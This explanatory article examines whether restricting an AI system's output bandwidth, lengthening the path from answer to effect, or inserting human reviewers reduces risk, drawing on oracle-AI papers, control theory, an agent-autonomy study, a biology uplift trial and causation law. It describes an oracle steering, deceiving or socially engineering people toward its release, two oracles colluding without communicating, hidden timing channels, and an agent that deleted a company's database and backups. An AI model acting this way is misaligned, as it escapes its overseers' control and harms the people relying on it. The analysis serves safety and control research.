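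Counting bits or steps also requires a point where the output leaves the system. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that present agents have such a point, because a trained model produces text and ordinary software turns that text into tool calls. The paper holds that this split makes agents easier to govern but can also create bottlenecks, and contrasts it with brains, where prediction sits inside layers of feedback control. If developers built agents more like brains, an inspector might not find a single channel to measure. *Behind the Paper*, an author's note on a philosophical article about assistants and agents, describes action as extending beyond the model, across people, AI systems and institutions. On that view, the profile should grade the whole arrangement, including the valve's motor and the committee's rules.

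### Safer and still dangerous

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom defended a difference of degree in 2012, though they made only modest claims for it. *Thinking inside the box* defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world "except by answering questions". This definition already counts an answer as a kind of action, so pointing out that every output has effects is no objection to it. The three worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed, and solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected. Restricting the system to answers is a narrower approach, but they found considerable challenges even there.

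Their verdict that an oracle might be safer but is still potentially dangerous could be true even if both kinds of system are too dangerous to build. It also compares only the ends of the range, so it doesn't help the dam's owner decide whether to worry more about the valve or the report. Confining a system to answers prevents some kinds of harm but does not correct a flawed goal, which is one reason to expect some danger to remain.

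Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, gave a different reason to care about the distinction. He was replying to the argument that oracles are pointless because companies will always earn more from agents. Byrnes thought people would eventually have to agree not to build the most dangerous systems, however safe their own designs were, and that stopping at oracles would make the agreement easier to keep. A rogue employee could just delete the part of an agent that asks for permission. Turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent would take more work, although he admitted that this barrier was probably not very high and might not exist.

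He put more weight on having a rule that outsiders could check: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities.) An auditor might be able to verify this, whereas a rule allowing only agents with sufficiently low impact would lead to endless argument about how low is low enough.

A commenter objected that an AI that could change only pixels could do nothing at all, because it also has to change the voltages in its transistors and the brain of whoever reads the screen. Bright lines, the commenter wrote, "exist in the map, not the territory". The same is true of the legal alcohol limit for drivers, which differs between countries and doesn't match any sudden change in the blood. But police can measure a driver's blood alcohol, and drivers know the limit. A line that people draw can be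 useful as long as the risk really does rise with the amount, as the risk of a crash does with alcohol.

A more serious objection is that it is unclear which systems the rule covers. Byrnes wanted it to cover only general AI that models the world, so that narrow robots and automated systems could keep operating, but he wasn't sure how to draw that line. As a commenter pointed out, a company whose systems get a little more capable with every upgrade will insist that they are still narrow. The pixel rule is sharp, but the companies with the most to gain would dispute whether it applies to their systems. The technological barrier has also weakened, since developers now routinely connect the same models to a chat window or to a set of tools.

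Byrnes marked the post "low confidence" when he wrote it, and he assumed that oracles would be honest and would not manipulate anyone. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post was old, contained some errors and certainly did not reflect his current thinking, but he did not say which parts he had given up. The argument for a checkable rule doesn't depend on his endorsement, but it would be misleading to cite him as a current supporter of it.

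### Four questions about an output

*From Recommender to Actor* (Rashid, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to separate advice from action. It covers language models that look up documents before they answer and, increasingly, can also call other software. Rashid argues that when one system retrieves information, reasons about it and carries out the result, responsibility becomes hard to assign, human oversight weakens, and people trust the system too much or too little. Rashid proposes four criteria for when an output stops being information and becomes an intervention in the world: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience.

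In a post about the paper, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, Rashid turns the criteria into plain questions. Here they are for the two systems at the dam.

| Question | Model that works the valve | Model that writes the report |
|---|---|---|
| Can it change something outside itself? | Yes, at once | Only through the committee |
| Does it choose the means? | Barely, since it can only open or shut the valve | Yes, it chooses what to propose and how to argue for it |
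| Would the consequences be hard to undo? | Yes, once the water is out | Depends on what the committee approves |
| Does it matter for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust? | Yes | Yes |

According to the post, a system that gets a yes to these questions has "delegated executable authority" and is no longer a simple assistant. Neither system at the dam gets four clear yeses. If action required all four, the valve would count as a mere assistant because it has so little choice of means, even though it can drown people. Rashid presents the account as a threshold, but each criterion comes in degrees. For example, a payment that a bank can sometimes recall within the hour is easier to reverse than a flood, which nobody can recall. The four questions seem more useful as another profile than as a pass-or-fail test.

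Bandwidth, path and deliberation all describe how an output reaches the world, so a model that operates a garden sprinkler would score the same on them as one that operates a dam's valve. Irreversibility and moral salience describe the output's effects. A profile that adds these two could meet the risk condition across different tasks, which the first three measures alone cannot do.

Rashid mostly worries that people will become passive. The post describes how Rashid ran two AI agents on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep a program apart from the real one. Rashid used one agent to keep up with news and new tools, but before long it was diagnosing driver faults, changing system settings and looking for cheap flights. Each step was convenient, and each removed a pause in which a person might have asked whether to act at all. The paper's remedies suit this kind of drift: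 designers should keep a record of how each action came about, make actions easy to interrupt or reverse, and limit what a user can delegate. A record helps people correct an honest mistake afterwards, but it does not restore what was lost.

The post also draws a contrast with older advisory systems, where "a person still had to press the button". Other recent work suggests that this is a poor place to draw the line, because a person can press the button and still decide very little. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which compares the advisers people choose for consultation, for drafting and for acting on their behalf, cites evidence that AI suggestions influence what people write and the opinions they express even when they have final approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out a scheme for classifying real conversations with AI. Under its guidelines, a user keeps full agency only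 by actively making the decisions, and being able in theory to reject the advice is not enough. Numbered instructions about what to do next count as a warning sign, even though the user carries out every step.

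## Does limiting how much a system can say reduce risk?

An officer who approves a 50-page plan may have decided very little, because the plan supplies the arguments as well as the choices. One remedy is to limit the system to answers too short to contain an argument. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an oracle that could answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer carries at most log2(3) bits of information, or about 1.6.

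The three were worried about social engineering, getting people to do something by exploiting their weaknesses. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) quotes their warning that an advanced oracle could offer people a world without poverty or disease, guess each person's weak points and play on rivalries between institutions. An oracle can't do much of this with three words. It would need many answers to convey what would fit in one paragraph, and it can't raise a subject that nobody has asked about.

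This slows manipulation down, but the three did not think it would stop an oracle from steering people through the content of its answers. Suppose a government asks whether a neighbouring country is about to attack. A false "yes" could start a war, and the oracle needs no eloquence if the government has already decided to believe it. An oracle can also steer people by answering "undetermined" whenever they ask about one supplier, which will send them to another.

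The limit also has to cover everything about an answer that people can notice, including its timing. If the oracle can reply after any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, its three possible answers become 3 × 60 = 180 distinguishable replies, which carry about 7.5 bits, nearly five times as much as the answers alone. Its operators can remove the extra bits by holding every answer until the minute is up.

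### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed this idea into the low-bandwidth oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They begin with a deliberately pessimistic model in which a person asks a question and the oracle picks one output from o1, o2, ..., on and e. The outputs o1 to on end the exchange. Choosing e leads, perhaps through a long series of events, to the oracle's release from confinement, which earns it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward and is clever enough to find e will therefore always choose it.

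Armstrong and O'Rourke don't claim to know that real systems would behave like this. They assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle because nobody knows how capable future systems will be, and a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

The solution is to exclude e by letting the oracle choose only from a list L of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. The oracle would still get more reward from e, but it can't output it, so the design doesn't depend on giving the oracle good aims.

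Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that people who want to allow general messages estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could lead to escape, and permit only shorter ones. If K were six bits, for example, the system could be allowed to send any of the 32 five-bit messages.

K is hard to estimate because it depends on who or what receives the message. A single bit can be dangerous if it operates the valve of a dam. A beginner might need thousands of words of instructions to build a weapon, but an engineer who has worked out everything except one temperature needs only a number. K therefore falls as readers learn more and as people connect the output to more machinery, so a list that was once safe may become unsafe even if nobody changes the oracle.

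The list gives the possible answers, and the reward determines what the oracle is trying to answer. Suppose L contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer this reward:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. Choosing the best company earns 1 and choosing the worst earns 0. With 101 companies, choosing the tenth best earns 91/100. The question would be a poor one if naming a company made investors buy its shares, but that problem arises however short the answer is.

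The reward also has to be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the present question. Otherwise, the oracle could collect its reward by giving a series of individually harmless answers that together amount to e. In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, a reader asked whether this just assumes that the AI will behave well.

Limiting how much a system can say reduces risk to some extent. Developers can stop counting reward when a question closes, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained system will optimize only for that question. They can also reset the system after each question, a proposed control that Sarma and Hay list as a way to prevent long-term social engineering. A reset erases the system's memory, but people who read its earlier answers still remember them and may have acted on them.

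### Splitting ten bits into two fives

Suppose the funder is confident that five-bit messages are safe, but wants to pick one of 1,024 projects, which takes ten bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the tempting shortcut of asking two oracles for five bits each. The funder could sort the projects into 32 folders of 32, then have one oracle name a folder and the other name a position within it. Each oracle would choose from only 32 options, but their two answers together would pick out one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 projects.

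The funder has reviewed the 32 messages in L, but the combined answer is one of the 1,024 pairs in L × L. The review shows that each message is safe on its own, but the funder hasn't reviewed the pairs. Two safe messages could be dangerous together, just as bleach and ammonia are safe to store separately but produce a poisonous gas when mixed.

Suppose folder 19, position 7 is the only dangerous pair. Both oracles can work this out from the same facts, so they can collude without communicating. If both earn the most when the funder acts on that pair, the folder oracle will output 19 and the position oracle will output 7.

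To prevent this, the funder has to run the folder oracle first, check that the folder contains the right answer, give the oracle its reward and shut it down before running the position oracle. Since the folder oracle can then gain nothing from a later disaster, it does best by naming the right folder.

L × L is still not safe in this case, although Armstrong and O'Rourke see no remaining problem. The position oracle chooses among 32 complete answers, and if the dangerous pair is equally likely to be anywhere, there is a 1 in 32 chance that it is in the right folder and so among them. Checking the folder prevents the folder oracle from deliberately leading the funder to the dangerous pair, but the funder could still reach it by chance. The funder should therefore review the position oracle's list again once it knows the folder, which means examining 32 pairs instead of 1,024.

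Some questions can be split into parts so that each answer can be checked before the next part is asked. A water company with one burst pipe somewhere in 1,024 streets could ask an oracle which of 32 districts the pipe is in. Engineers then close that district's main. If the water loss stops, the oracle was right, and the company can safely ask about the street. The funder can't check an answer this way, because confirming that a folder contains the best of all 1,024 projects would require comparing the projects in that folder with those in the other 31, which is nearly the whole task.

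Judging a complete answer is easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the project the oracle picks and another drawn at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its project turns out. The funder can make this comparison as subjective as it likes. But it has to pay for a second grant with every answer, and if projects last three years, each comparison takes three years.

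### How many outcomes, and how large

Output bandwidth limits how many outcomes a system can choose among. It does not limit how large each of those outcomes is.

Giving a system fewer answers to choose from reduces risk even if the system has the worst possible aims. Suppose that picking an answer at random from a list of 1,024 would lead to disaster one time in a million. Because that is the average across the list, the most dangerous answer can lead to disaster at most 1,024 times in a million, or about one time in a thousand. If the list had only two answers and the same average, the maximum would be two times in a million.

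This protection depends on how safe the listed answers are. At the dam, one of the two answers floods the valley when people are downstream. A system that picked at random would flood it half the time, and a hostile system could flood it every time.

The size of an outcome depends on what people and machines do when they receive the answer, so the same ten bits can release a small grant or a huge one. The low-bandwidth oracle addresses the size of outcomes as well as their number, because people choose which answers go on the list L and can leave out any with terrible consequences. A regulation that only capped the number of bits would not require this selection.

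The benefit is more mixed against accidental error, because short answers make the worst case easier to plan for but can make an ordinary mistake harder to notice. A surgeon who asks whether to operate can get a wrong answer from a yes-or-no oracle just as easily as from one that writes a page. Because the yes-or-no oracle has only two possible answers, the hospital can prepare for both, for example by requiring another scan after every "yes". But a bare "yes" contains no reasoning to check, whereas the page might have revealed that the oracle had confused two patients.

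### Can a yes-or-no oracle take over?

In 2020, a writer using the name aiiixiii posted *A Proof Against Oracle AI* on LessWrong, arguing that even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could be dangerous. The argument is only a sketch and goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent oracle has some aim of its own. For a long time it answers every question correctly, until people trust it completely.
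2. At some point, it works out the best procedure for achieving its aim. A procedure is an algorithm, so a finite string of 0s and 1s can encode it.
3. Yes-or-no answers can reproduce any such string, through questions like "Is the first bit 1?"
4. The oracle can therefore work the procedure into its answers, and people will carry it out because they trust the oracle and can't see the whole plan.

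Step 3 is right, and it matters most when it is the user who wants the harm. Such a user can ask for a dangerous program one bit at a time. A 10,000-byte program has 80,000 bits, so extracting it at one question a minute for eight hours a day would take 167 days. A script that asked ten questions a second would take less than two and a quarter hours, unless somebody limited the number of questions.

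Step 4 does not follow. People ask oracles about bridges and drugs, and nobody runs the resulting string of yeses and noes as a program. An oracle that tried to spell out its procedure in those answers would have to answer falsely about half the time, because the true answers are unrelated to the procedure's bits. An 80,000-bit procedure would require about 40,000 false answers, and if people could check even a few of them, they would stop trusting the oracle long before it finished.

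A stronger version of the argument does not need the secret code. Suppose engineers designing a power station ask a yes-or-no oracle about 200 choices, each of which depends on the earlier ones. By the end, the oracle has selected one design out of as many as 2^200. Every answer was about the power station, and the engineers will build the result because it is their own design. When two options are about equally good, the oracle can favour either without giving a false answer.

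This version needs an oracle that plans across all 200 questions, and episodic reward is supposed to prevent that. The engineers could also write all their questions in advance, so that earlier answers can't influence later questions. But it is hard to write detailed questions about a power station before deciding what kind to build. Engineers give the oracle more control the more their project benefits from follow-up questions.

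### What a bit of information can control

Since a few bits can sometimes do so much, it would be useful to have a law connecting the size of an effect to the number of bits behind it. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a theorem that looks a little like one. It concerns controllers, which are devices that act on a system to bring it into a desired state. They measure a controller's success by how much it reduces the system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about the system's state, in bits:

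H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x, and the sum runs over all possible states. A fair coin in the air has one bit of entropy, and a coin lying heads up on a table has none.

A controller can act blindly, like a hand brake that works the same way whatever the car is doing. Engineers call this open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the controller observes the system first and acts on what it finds. The theorem compares the two:

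ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the entropy that the controller removes when it can observe the system, and ΔH_open is the most it could remove by any action without observing the system. The last term, I(X;C), is the mutual information between the system's starting state X and the controller's state C, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. So each bit the controller learns about X lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could have removed without observing the system.

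Observing the system reduces the uncertainty about its state from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C). The controller then chooses an action, which can remove at most ΔH_open of the remaining uncertainty. The final entropy is therefore at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH_open, which is the theorem in another form.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a single bit that the controller can leave alone or flip. Suppose the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller has to make it 0. Flipping it blindly leaves it as uncertain as before, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that can see the bit flips it only when it is 1, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd also consider a faulty sensor in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. If it is wrong 11% of the time, it supplies about half a bit of information, and the controller removes about half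 a bit of entropy.

This theorem concerns the information the controller receives, whereas output bandwidth measures the information the oracle gives out. The two are connected if the oracle's answer alone determines which action people take. An answer chosen from a list of n can carry at most log2(n) bits about the state of the world. In that case, acting on the answer can remove at most log2(n) bits more entropy than the best action chosen without information about that state, however much the oracle knows.

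This is a weak safety guarantee, partly because blind action can achieve a great deal. If a city has 10,000 street lamps, each on or off at random, a master switch that turns them all off removes 10,000 bits of entropy. The person who presses it doesn't need to know anything about the lamps. The theorem puts no limit on how powerful such a switch can be.

Entropy also doesn't measure harm, since a valley that is certain to flood and one that is certain to stay dry both have zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd write that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy, and that other purposes may call for other measures, such as distance from a target or energy use. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to the broader class of convex cost functions. To apply such a result to an oracle, someone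 would still have to specify what counts as a cost, which is much harder for a society than for a machine.

A password shows another weakness of the bound. Suppose a computer holds a million bits of random data, and anyone who types the right 50-bit password can erase them all. A blind guess has a 1 in 2^50 chance of being right, so on average it removes about a billionth of a bit of entropy, while someone who knows the password can remove a million bits. The 50 bits of information seem to produce a million bits of control. This is consistent with the theorem because ΔH_open is a maximum over every possible starting distribution, including one in which the password is certain to be whatever the guesser types. In that case a blind guess also erases everything, so ΔH_open is already a million bits. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of up to a million and 50 bits, which makes the bound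 almost useless here.

A ten-character password from an alphabet of 32 is also just 50 bits. If an oracle could work out such a password, and somebody would type it in, K would be at most 50 bits.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) gives the bound for a single action, but people will rarely ask an oracle only one question. The paper refers to separate results for repeated actions.

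### What short answers leave out

A 300-word chatbot reply carries at least 300 bits, by the rough count used for the funding plan, and at most about 14,400, if it has 1,800 characters stored at eight bits each. Even the lower figure is 60 times the five-bit limit in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. As with the plans, nobody could review every possible reply in advance. Getting the same reply through five-bit questions would take at least 60 of them, with a check after each one. Present models routinely write programs and reports many times longer than this. A company could not turn a chatbot into a low-bandwidth oracle by adjusting a setting, because the limit would rule out almost everything its customers use the chatbot for.

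The greatest loss from limiting a system's output is new ideas. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose among 1,024 research projects, but it can't propose another or explain its choice. The limit rules out much of what people hope to get from very capable AI, such as a new theory or an unexpected treatment.

People can keep some of the usefulness by writing the options themselves. An editor with 32 finished drafts could ask an oracle which one to print. The oracle's answer would contain only five bits of information, but readers would get a 3,000-word article. The same approach suits a laboratory that can afford to test only one of its 32 candidate drugs, or a village deciding where to drill a well. In each case, people come up with the options and can check that every one is acceptable, and the oracle judges which is best.

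Sarma and Hay propose restricting the subject of a system's answers instead of their length. They treat computer algebra systems, programs that solve equations and manipulate formulas, as primitive oracles for mathematics. They want to integrate these with theorem provers, which verify that each step of a proof follows from stated axioms. A proof might run to millions of bits, but nobody has to read it. If people write the statement themselves and learn only that the checker has accepted a proof of it, they receive only one bit.

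The checker has to be sound. Sarma and Hay warn that a more general AI could exploit flaws in a mathematical oracle to manipulate users, for instance by giving answers that are difficult to verify. The approach also works only for questions whose answers can be proved, and no proof can establish which of 1,024 research projects most deserves the money.

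## Does a longer chain of steps between answer and effect reduce risk?

To carry out a 50-page plan, people may have to order materials, build a machine and switch it on, and the plan can fail at any of these steps. So people who want the longer answer can instead try to add steps between the answer and its effect. How much this helps depends on what they add.

### Four kinds of length

The path from an answer to its effect can be long because it has many steps, takes a long time, passes through many independent parties, or has many points where something can stop or reverse it. Three invented examples show that these properties don't have to occur together.

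| Process | Steps | Time | Independent parties | Chances to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs compile, package, copy and install a software update | 40 | 6 minutes | 1 | None |
| A scheduled email goes out after a week | 1 | 7 days | 1 | Any time that week |
| Directors of two firms sign a contract | 2 | 10 minutes | 2 | 2 |

The software update goes through by far the most steps, but a customer whose computer it breaks is no better off for that. Replacing ten of those steps with one test that blocks faulty updates would make the process shorter and safer. The contract takes only ten minutes, but either director can stop it by refusing to sign.

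Real AI agents show the same pattern. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that its Claude models took through customers' software. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

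Time can be misleading too. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. In a longer stretch, the agent does more before it stops or a user interrupts it. These figures come from one company, which used Claude to classify the actions and could not see whether customers reviewed the results later.

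When the chain is short, many agents can act within days, before the people responsible for them understand what is happening. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations' systems show this.

### When the chances multiply

The usual case for a long path is that a harmful answer has to get through all of it. Imagine that the manager of a swimming pool asks an AI model how much chlorine to add, and the model gives a dangerously high figure. To hurt a swimmer, the error has to get past the manager, the technician who measures out the chlorine, and a sensor that shuts off the pump. If each of them misses one such error in ten, then only 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand, will reach the water. In general, if an error gets past step i with probability p_i, then

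P(harm) = p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n

A fourth check as good as the others would reduce the risk to one in 10,000.

This formula assumes that the steps fail independently, so the technician is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the manager missed it. Otherwise, each p_i has to be the chance that step i fails given that all the earlier steps have failed, which can be much higher.

For example, the manager might use the model's figure to set the sensor's alarm level. The sensor will then almost never react to the overdose, and the risk rises to about one in a hundred. If the technician also asks the model whether the dose looks right and accepts its answer, the risk is about one in ten. Two of the pool's three checks now depend on the answer they were supposed to check.

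A shared cause also limits what extra checks can achieve. Let c be the chance that something defeats every check at once, and p the chance that an error otherwise gets past any one of them. The chance that it gets past all n is

c + (1 − c)p^n

If c is 2% and p is 10%, three checks let through about 2.1% of errors, which is 21 times as many as the simple formula gives. Seven more checks would reduce this only to about 2%. Getting below 2% would require finding and removing the shared cause.

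Software companies face this problem when they have the same model write and review code. Suppose the model makes a mistake in one change out of ten, and misses one in ten of the mistakes human programmers make. Multiplying these rates gives one bad change in a hundred. But if the model made a mistake because it misunderstood what the customer wanted, it may well misunderstand again during review. If it misses eight in ten of its own mistakes, eight changes in a hundred will be bad. A model from another company might catch more of them, but the two models could still share errors learned from similar training data.

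Dependence between checks can also make the pool safer. If the manager catches every misplaced decimal point and the technician catches every wrong chemical, each might miss half of all errors while the two together miss none. The simple formula would give a quarter missed. Adding a check that catches what the others miss therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind. All these figures are for accidental errors and would be far too optimistic for an adversarial system.

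### When any step can do the harm

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that harm requires every step to go wrong. That is true in the chlorine example, but an agent can do harm with any one of its actions, so a longer chain gives it more opportunities to do so.

Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions it examined, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But even a low rate per action can make an irreversible action likely over a long job. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would include at least one about 55% of the time. The real figure is probably different, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. Most irreversible actions also do no harm.

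Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a step succeeds only one time in ten and attempts are independent, somebody who can try it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The step is a much stronger barrier if each attempt takes substantial resources or attracts attention.

When many users receive the same answer, they can all be harmed at once, even if a long chain of steps separates the answer from the harm. Say 10,000 farmers each choose a variety of wheat, with a 1% chance of choosing one that a disease will destroy. If they choose independently, about 100 lose their crop in a typical year, and their neighbours can help them. If they all follow one model's recommendation, nobody loses a crop in 99 years out of 100, and everybody does in the other year. The average loss is the same either way, but only the shared recommendation can cause a famine. Each farmer has to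 buy the seed, plant it and wait months for a harvest, but these steps do nothing to prevent the shared failure.

### Delay and reversal

The timing of a delay also matters. If the farmers have a month between choosing the seed and planting it, a plant scientist might warn them in time. Once the wheat is in the ground, it is too late to plant something else, even though more time may pass before anyone sees the disease. A delay before the harm gives people time to prevent it, but if they are slow to discover the harm, more of it accumulates. The diseases that asbestos causes, for example, usually appear decades after people breathe it in, and builders went on installing it in the meantime.

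Even a well-timed delay helps only if somebody learns something during it and has the power to act. A bank that holds every payment for a day gains little if nobody looks at the payments until after they have been sent.

Making an action reversible can reduce risk without adding steps before it takes effect. If a computer keeps deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days, the user can still delete a file with one click but can recover it during that time. This protection fails if whatever deletes the file can also empty the bin, as happened with the agent that deleted a company's database along with its backups. Backups the agent could not reach would have been an independent safeguard.

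### Novices in a laboratory

Physical work can stop a wrong answer from taking effect even when the answer might convince a reviewer, because an experiment will usually fail if its instructions are wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far language models could help beginners with such work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

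Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods or which materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

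The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people would complete the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with language models reducing a beginner's chances to about a quarter of what they would otherwise be, and also with language models multiplying those chances by more than two and a half.

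About 95% of participants with language models failed to complete the central tasks, although such models do very well on written biology tests. One reason was that the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence that physical steps can keep some answers from leading to effects, but it didn't compare a long path with a short one, since both groups had to do the same work. It is weak evidence about how much the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted rates of 12% without models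 and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. The actual rates were much lower, but the confidence interval still includes that ratio.

Other measures suggested some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People may have got past the early steps with the models' help and then failed at later ones.

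Multiplying the average success rates for a project's tasks underestimates the risk from the whole project, because someone who is good at one task is likely to be good at the next. Suppose half of a group have a 90% chance of succeeding at each of three tasks and the other half have a 10% chance. The average for each task is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives a 12.5% chance of completing all three. The actual share who would complete all three is 36.5%, almost all of them from the skilled half. Hong and colleagues allowed for such differences in skill in their pooled analysis.

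The trial is also out of date. It used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that were current in mid-2025, with their safety classifiers turned off. GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out since. Long lags are common in this kind of research. In medicine, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the median randomised trial that named its language model had tested one released 21 months earlier.

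The real path would be harder than the trial in some ways, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It could also be easier in other ways, since a determined person might have years instead of eight weeks and might get skilled help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people could connect newer models to tools that automate laboratory work, which would leave fewer steps for a beginner to do by hand.

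Difficult laboratory work stops useful projects as well as harmful ones. A student who wants to make a gene therapy also has to grow cells and assemble DNA, and is just as likely to fail as someone who wants to cause harm. Adding difficult steps reduces harm relative to benefit only if the steps stop harmful projects more often than useful ones. A safety review can do this if the reviewers know what to look for, but a difficult technique usually can't.

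### The last free choice

Courts often have to decide whether somebody who starts a chain of events is responsible for how it ends. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a later person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, unless the two are acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) describes how the House of Lords, then the highest court for English criminal cases, endorsed this principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*. A man had supplied a drug to somebody who injected himself with it and died. Because the victim had chosen to inject it, the supplier was not legally the cause of his death.

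By analogy, an officer who knowingly approves a bad grant would be responsible for it, and whoever recommended it would not. That may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't show that the recommendation was any safer. Supplying dangerous drugs makes deaths more likely even if every user chooses freely, and a court's later decision about who caused a death doesn't change that.

A recent English case separates the two questions. In 2019, a jury convicted Benjamin Field of murdering Peter Farquhar, who had died after taking whisky and a sedative. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in *Benjamin Field and The King* (2026), partly because a companion's secret intention that Farquhar die would not make Farquhar's decision to drink whisky any less free, deliberate and informed. In December, the UK Supreme Court agreed that the supplier's intention does not determine whether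 such a choice is informed, and Field now faces a retrial, according to LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*.

The Supreme Court reasoned that whisky has the same effects whoever pours it. But someone deciding whether to keep taking an adviser's advice would want to know the adviser's aims, because those aims affect what the adviser will recommend next. A choice can therefore count as legally informed even when the person making it doesn't know the fact that matters most for predicting harm.

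The law does not apply the principle consistently either. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses a victim who refused a life-saving blood transfusion for religious reasons. She had considered her refusal carefully, but the court held that her attacker had caused her death. The article argues that courts should weigh several factors, including whether the first person could have foreseen the outcome, instead of asking only whether a later choice was free.

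In October 2026, Canada's Supreme Court separated two questions in a negligence case, *Hemmings v Padmore*. The first is "factual causation", which the judgment treats as the only strictly causal question (quoted in Plaxton, *The dustbin of history?*, 2026). Courts usually decide it by asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's breach (BLG, *Supreme Court of Canada clarifies law of causation*, 2026). The second, which the judges called remoteness, is whether the connection is close enough for the defendant to be liable, and it depends partly on values. Anyone assessing an AI system's risk has to start with the factual question of how much less harm there would be without the system's answers.

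People easily mix up the two questions because they tend to pick out free choices as causes. Summers reports in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychological experiments support this part of Hart and Honoré's theory. When an officer stands between a model and a payment, people may see the officer as the cause of a bad grant and conclude that the model has become safer, even if just as many bad grants go through.

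Assigning responsibility can still affect risk through incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a view, common among legal economists, that liability exists to encourage people to prevent harm. If the officer alone is liable, the officer has more reason to check the model's recommendations, but the developer has less reason to improve them. This rule would reduce bad grants only if the officer's extra care prevented more of them than the developer's would have.

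## Does a person who decides in between reduce risk?

An officer who is liable for bad grants has a reason to check the model's recommendations, but may still be unable to tell good ones from bad. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began examining this kind of check decades before language models existed, mostly in cockpits and control rooms.

### Ten levels and four stages

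Sheridan and Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), studied how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. They described ten levels between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything. In the form that later researchers adopted, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
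| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

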